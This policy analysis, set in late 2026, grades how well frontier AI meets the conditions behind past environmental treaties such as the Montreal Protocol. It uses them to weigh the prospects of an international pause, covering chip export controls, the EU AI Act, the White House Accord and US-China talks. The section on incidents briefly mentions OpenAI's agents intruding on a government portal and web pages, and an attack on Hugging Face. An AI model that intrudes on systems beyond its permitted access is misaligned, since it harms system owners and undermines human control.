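The restriction tested here is an international agreement to slow or stop work on more capable frontier AI until developers could show it was safe enough. A weaker agreement, for example on reporting incidents, would face fewer obstacles. The table shows how well AI in December 2026 met each of the eight conditions that helped governments agree in earlier cases.

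| Condition | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few bear the cost | Partial | Few companies build frontier models, but most are in the two most powerful states |
| Substitute | Absent | Narrower systems can do some of the work, but nothing replaces general capability |
| No veto | Absent | No treaty body can bind the United States or China by majority |
| Trade or market leverage | Partial | Chip controls and the European market exist, but nobody uses them to obtain restraint |
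| Earlier national or regional action | Partial | Existing laws require disclosure and risk management, not limits |
| Event and campaign | Present | The 2026 incidents, a letter from AI company employees and an election |
| Detectable breaches | Partial | Large data centres are visible, but the research inside them is not |
| Revisable terms | Partial | Governments could relax most of the proposals, but a state might not recover a lost lead |

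By these grades, AI is closest to the Cartagena Protocol, differing by one step on each of four conditions. Governments adopted that treaty only after removing grain from the consent procedure, and the United States never joined. But AI is almost as close to the Montreal Protocol, which succeeded, and to the gene-drive moratorium, which failed. The details therefore matter more than a count of conditions, which predicts very little.

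### A few companies in two powerful states

Frontier AI production is more concentrated than CFC production was. DuPont had about a quarter of the CFC market, whereas Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

The group of developers is larger and still growing. According to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), on 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters that anyone can download and modify. A rule that binds developers does little about copies already on other people's computers.

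Most states could vote to restrict frontier AI at little cost to themselves, as they did when they voted to ban radioactive dumping. The cost would fall on the United States and China, which are also the states best able to ignore the vote. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’* points out that AI companies' valuations depend on expectations of further breakthroughs, so investors would lose money too, even if every existing product stayed on sale.

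### Narrower systems as a substitute

Supporters of restraint argue that people could have much of what they want from AI without building more general systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its developers a share of a Nobel Prize, but it cannot plan an attack on another company's servers. Under most proposals for a pause, people could also keep using existing general models and would lose only the improvements, whereas the phase-out of CFCs eventually removed the product itself.

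This argument is reasonable for medicine and science but less convincing for software companies and armies, which value general models because one system can do work that nobody planned for. Some narrow systems are dangerous too, since a model that designs useful proteins might also help design harmful ones.

Regulators would also have trouble distinguishing narrow AI from general AI. Inspectors can identify a CFC by its chemical formula, but TechRadar notes that a legal definition of superintelligence would require someone to decide when improvements across many abilities had gone too far. The ozone negotiators had a rough date and price for a CFC substitute in 1987, but nobody has offered either for a substitute for general capability.

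### No way to outvote the holdouts

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, sets general principles on human rights and democracy but has no procedure for limiting training. The UN General Assembly can act by majority, as it did in appointing its scientific panel over American opposition, but a resolution against frontier AI would not be binding. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China each have a veto.

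In November 2026, the United States opposed the creation of any such body. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, President Trump called AI almost completely good, with "some bad elements", and said the United States would not allow "any form of globalist regulation" of it (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). China speaks more favorably of global cooperation but has not offered to let other states vote on what its companies may train.

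### Chips and European customers

American controls on chip exports superficially resemble the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre has already installed, if it later starts renting them to such a customer.

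However, Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that rented access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. It also reports a former OpenAI researcher's claim that four Chinese companies built their latest models with chips that the United States bars from export to China. If that is true, the controls slowed those companies less than officials intended.

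The government has not applied the controls consistently either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the government had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then and Nvidia later halted its shipments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the best chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Still, each Chinese chip that replaces an American one makes a future American threat less effective.

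A more basic weakness is that the United States is not asking China for restraint in return for access to chips. A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by joining the treaty, but China cannot escape the chip controls by slowing down its own AI companies. Lau and colleagues describe a bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. If Congress passed it, American negotiators could no longer offer those chips in exchange for anything.

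Nobody is putting comparable pressure on the United States. The EU has some means to do so, because American companies want European customers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw the model. But a company could sell Europeans an older model and keep the newest one for its own research. Companies made CFCs to sell them, so closing a market removed much of the reason for making them. A frontier model is valuable to its developer before anyone has bought it, and loss of control could begin then.

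### State and European law

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and they require developers of the largest models to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. California enacted a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and New York enacted a similar law that December. None of these laws limits how capable a model may be. The American aerosol ban of 1978 was a stronger precedent for a treaty, because it stopped a major use of CFCs.

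Federal law may follow. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act in November, and Lau and colleagues report that the new version would override only weaker state laws. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

Two AI companies now want common rules for much the same reason as American CFC producers did in 1986. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The same day OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that shared standards were essential to keep cautious companies from falling behind (quoted in Phillips).

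These statements are evidence of a motive for common rules, but the companies have given up little so far. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). People said much the same about DuPont. The suspicion does not show that the rules would be bad in either case.

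### Incidents, a letter and an election

AI meets this condition better than most of the six agreements did. The attack on Hugging Face gave the public a concrete event, and OpenAI's agents also intruded on an Australian government portal and several American government pages, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports. The July letter on pacing automated AI research, which has 1,300 signatures, came from people who work at the AI companies. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), whereas DuPont's executives never talked about CFCs that way while they were selling them.

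AI was also an issue in the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The poll is weak evidence of support for limiting what models can do, because the question combined the two subjects and many people object to data centres over electricity prices or noise.

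The campaign is also less united than the one against ocean dumping. Greenpeace wanted the dumping to stop, while some critics of the AI companies want a slower pace and others want a pause or a permanent ban. Amodei wants a slower pace but rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)).

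### What inspectors could see

Training a model on 100,000 chips would take 150 megawatts if each chip drew 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. That is about as much power as 120,000 American homes use. Satellite images and electricity records would reveal the site, and inspectors could count the chips. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia has announced that some overseas cloud providers will have to verify where its chips are.

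It is much harder to find out what the chips are doing, because the same machines can train a new model or serve customers. Developers also keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less computing power. If they halved the requirement every year, then after three years a limit of 100,000 chips would allow a capability that once took 800,000.

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not how it uses the model internally. They would struggle even to confirm that Anthropic had waited its 14 days. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access". That could work within one country if the law required it. Between the United States and China, it would require each government to open its most valuable laboratories to people it suspects of spying.

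### Terms that governments could relax

Governments could shorten a waiting period or raise a capability threshold if new evidence showed that either was too strict. Anthropic has said its own 14-day period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A sceptical government can treat a restriction as a trial only if it can later return to its earlier position. Britain could in principle have resumed dumping after ten years, having lost only the cost of storage. But a state that temporarily paused its AI research while a rival secretly continued might never catch up.

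### Proposals that would put the burden on developers

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Superintelligence here means roughly AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

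Under the Statement, consensus would be needed to lift the prohibition, whereas in environmental politics it is usually needed to impose one. A fairly small group of worried experts could therefore keep the prohibition in place even if most of their colleagues thought the danger was slight.

The Statement sets a lower standard than the London Convention's parties did in 1985, when they asked for proof that dumping radioactive waste would do no harm, because scientists agree about many things they cannot strictly prove. However, they would have to agree about a system that nobody has built. Researchers could keep gathering evidence from weaker systems during the prohibition, whereas evidence about driftnet fishing stopped arriving when the fleets withdrew. But experts disagree about how much weaker systems reveal about stronger ones.

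The two demands also differ in how much harm an impossible standard would do. The states that had dumped waste could store it on land, so the harm to them was limited. If a safe superintelligence could cure many diseases, an impossible standard would prevent those cures, and the argument for the Statement would hold only if the danger were correspondingly large.

OpenAI's proposal is closer to a permit system. In September 2026 it called for developers to make a *safety case*, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a system is safe enough, before frontier training runs. Altman and Brockman added in November that progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Under the London Protocol, a port that wants to dump mud has a similar duty, but it answers to a national authority. A safety case would mean much less if the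 developer could approve its own.

Amodei's legislative outline addresses this more directly, because it would let the government block a model that failed independent tests. He also suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. If each model has to help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, however fast the research goes. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26, so it would hardly restrain the fastest kind of feedback loop, though it might give the company time to notice a dangerous model before using it.

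A waiting period by itself leaves the burden of proof on the critics, because work resumes when the time is up unless someone has found a reason to stop it. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September (ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026)) has the opposite default. According to TechRadar, companies would have to suspend advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety requirements, and superintelligence would be permanently illegal.

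| Proposal | What must happen before work goes ahead | If the evidence stays inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| London Convention resolution, 1985 | Studies find dumping safe, ideally with proof that it does no harm | The suspension continues |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | The prohibition continues |
| OpenAI's thresholds | The developer demonstrates sufficient safeguards | It depends on who judges them |
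| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days pass | Work resumes unless the government blocks the model |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Regulators set safety requirements | Advanced work may resume under the requirements, but superintelligence stays banned |

The Statement at least specifies what would end its prohibition. The bill's prohibition would stay in force until Congress passed another law, even if scientists unanimously agreed that superintelligence was safe.

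### The White House Accord

The American government has adopted none of these proposals. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results.

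Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. That seems accurate, because a company can follow every commitment and still train any model it likes. The auditor checks whether the controls work but does not assess whether the model should exist.

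On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

Voluntary promises sometimes become law, as many of the North Sea ministers' promises did. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027. But the North Sea promises came from governments that wanted limits, and this administration has repeatedly rejected broad federal legislation.

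Congress may try anyway. Sanders told the Senate on 2 December that AI was a "national emergency" and plans to reintroduce his bill in January. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 votes if every member votes, so they would need many Republicans.

### The dialogue with China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ slightly on timing. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026".

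Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November (Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)). Xi called for closer coordination so that AI always remains under human control. Trump told reporters that minimal safeguards were positive. When they asked what that meant, he said the two leaders had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

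Bessent announced only one result on AI, an understanding that people should always be involved in major military decisions. VOA reports that neither government put it in a written statement. Press accounts of the summit do not make clear whether this conversation was the promised November exchange or whether officials also met separately to compare testing methods. Veja reported at the time that the two sides still had to work out the details of the incident channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

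None of this restricts development, and Bessent said the same week that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The dialogue could still be useful, because a government that learns quickly about a foreign incident is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

### Why the precedents might transfer

Disagreement among AI experts is no greater an obstacle than the disagreements earlier negotiators overcame. States banned the dumping of radioactive waste even though most specialists expected it to do very little harm. AI governance therefore doesn't have to wait for researchers to agree on a probability of catastrophe.

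The ozone talks also began with an agreement that contained no limits, the 1985 Vienna Convention, and the Montreal Protocol followed only 30 months later. An observer in 1985 could have dismissed the convention much as people now dismiss the US–China dialogue. Between the two ozone agreements, there was a shocking event, an authoritative assessment and a change of position by industry. AI has already had a shocking event, the UN panel will publish its first full assessment in 2027, and two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have asked for binding rules. They have gone further than DuPont had in 1987, when it still denied that the evidence justified dramatic cuts.

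Governments that oppose a restriction can also change their position, as Japan did on driftnets within two months and the United States did on radioactive dumping within ten years. Trump's opposition is the position of the present administration. An American government that wanted an agreement would control more of the supply chain than any state did in the ozone talks.

Slowing down might also be easier to bear than it looks. Each country fears slowing down largely because the other would overtake it. If both slowed equally, they would keep their relative positions and lose only time.

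### Why they might not

That last argument depends on each side being able to trust the other, and here AI differs most from the earlier cases. Britain was no weaker for having stopped dumping radioactive waste while the Soviet Union secretly continued. States could sign the earlier agreements without good ways to detect cheating because another state's cheating did them little harm. If AI can speed up its own development, a government that stopped while its rival continued might face a lasting military disadvantage. Verification would then have to be far better than for any of the six agreements, even though much of the relevant activity is hard to observe.

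Partial participation would also achieve less with AI than with CFCs. If half the world's producers stop making CFCs and the others do not expand, emissions fall by about half. If half the frontier AI developers stop, the rest could still build the system everyone was worried about, perhaps only a little later.

The United States is the main holdout, and no one forced it to accept a heavy burden in any of the earlier agreements. American pressure helped end driftnet fishing, and the United States supported the ozone treaty from early in the negotiations. It disliked the Cartagena Protocol, so it stayed out and kept exporting. An agreement to stop frontier AI development would impose a heavy burden on it with no substitute, payment or credible threat, and no treaty in the comparison succeeded under those conditions.

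There may also be less time to reach an agreement on AI. Thirteen years passed between the first paper on CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and ten between the suspension of radioactive waste dumping at sea and the ban. Some researchers think AI could be doing months of research on its own by 2028. They may be wrong, but if they are right, an agreement that took as long as those did would come too late.

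At the end of 2026, the case that the same conditions hold for a pause or a ban on AI seems weaker than the case against. American opposition could fade after an election, but the incentive to cheat would remain under any president. The earlier agreements are a better guide to measures that a government would want even if its rival refused them, such as incident reports, outside evaluators and safety cases for its own companies. A country that adopts these gives up little of its lead and gains some of the inspectors and records that a later treaty would need.
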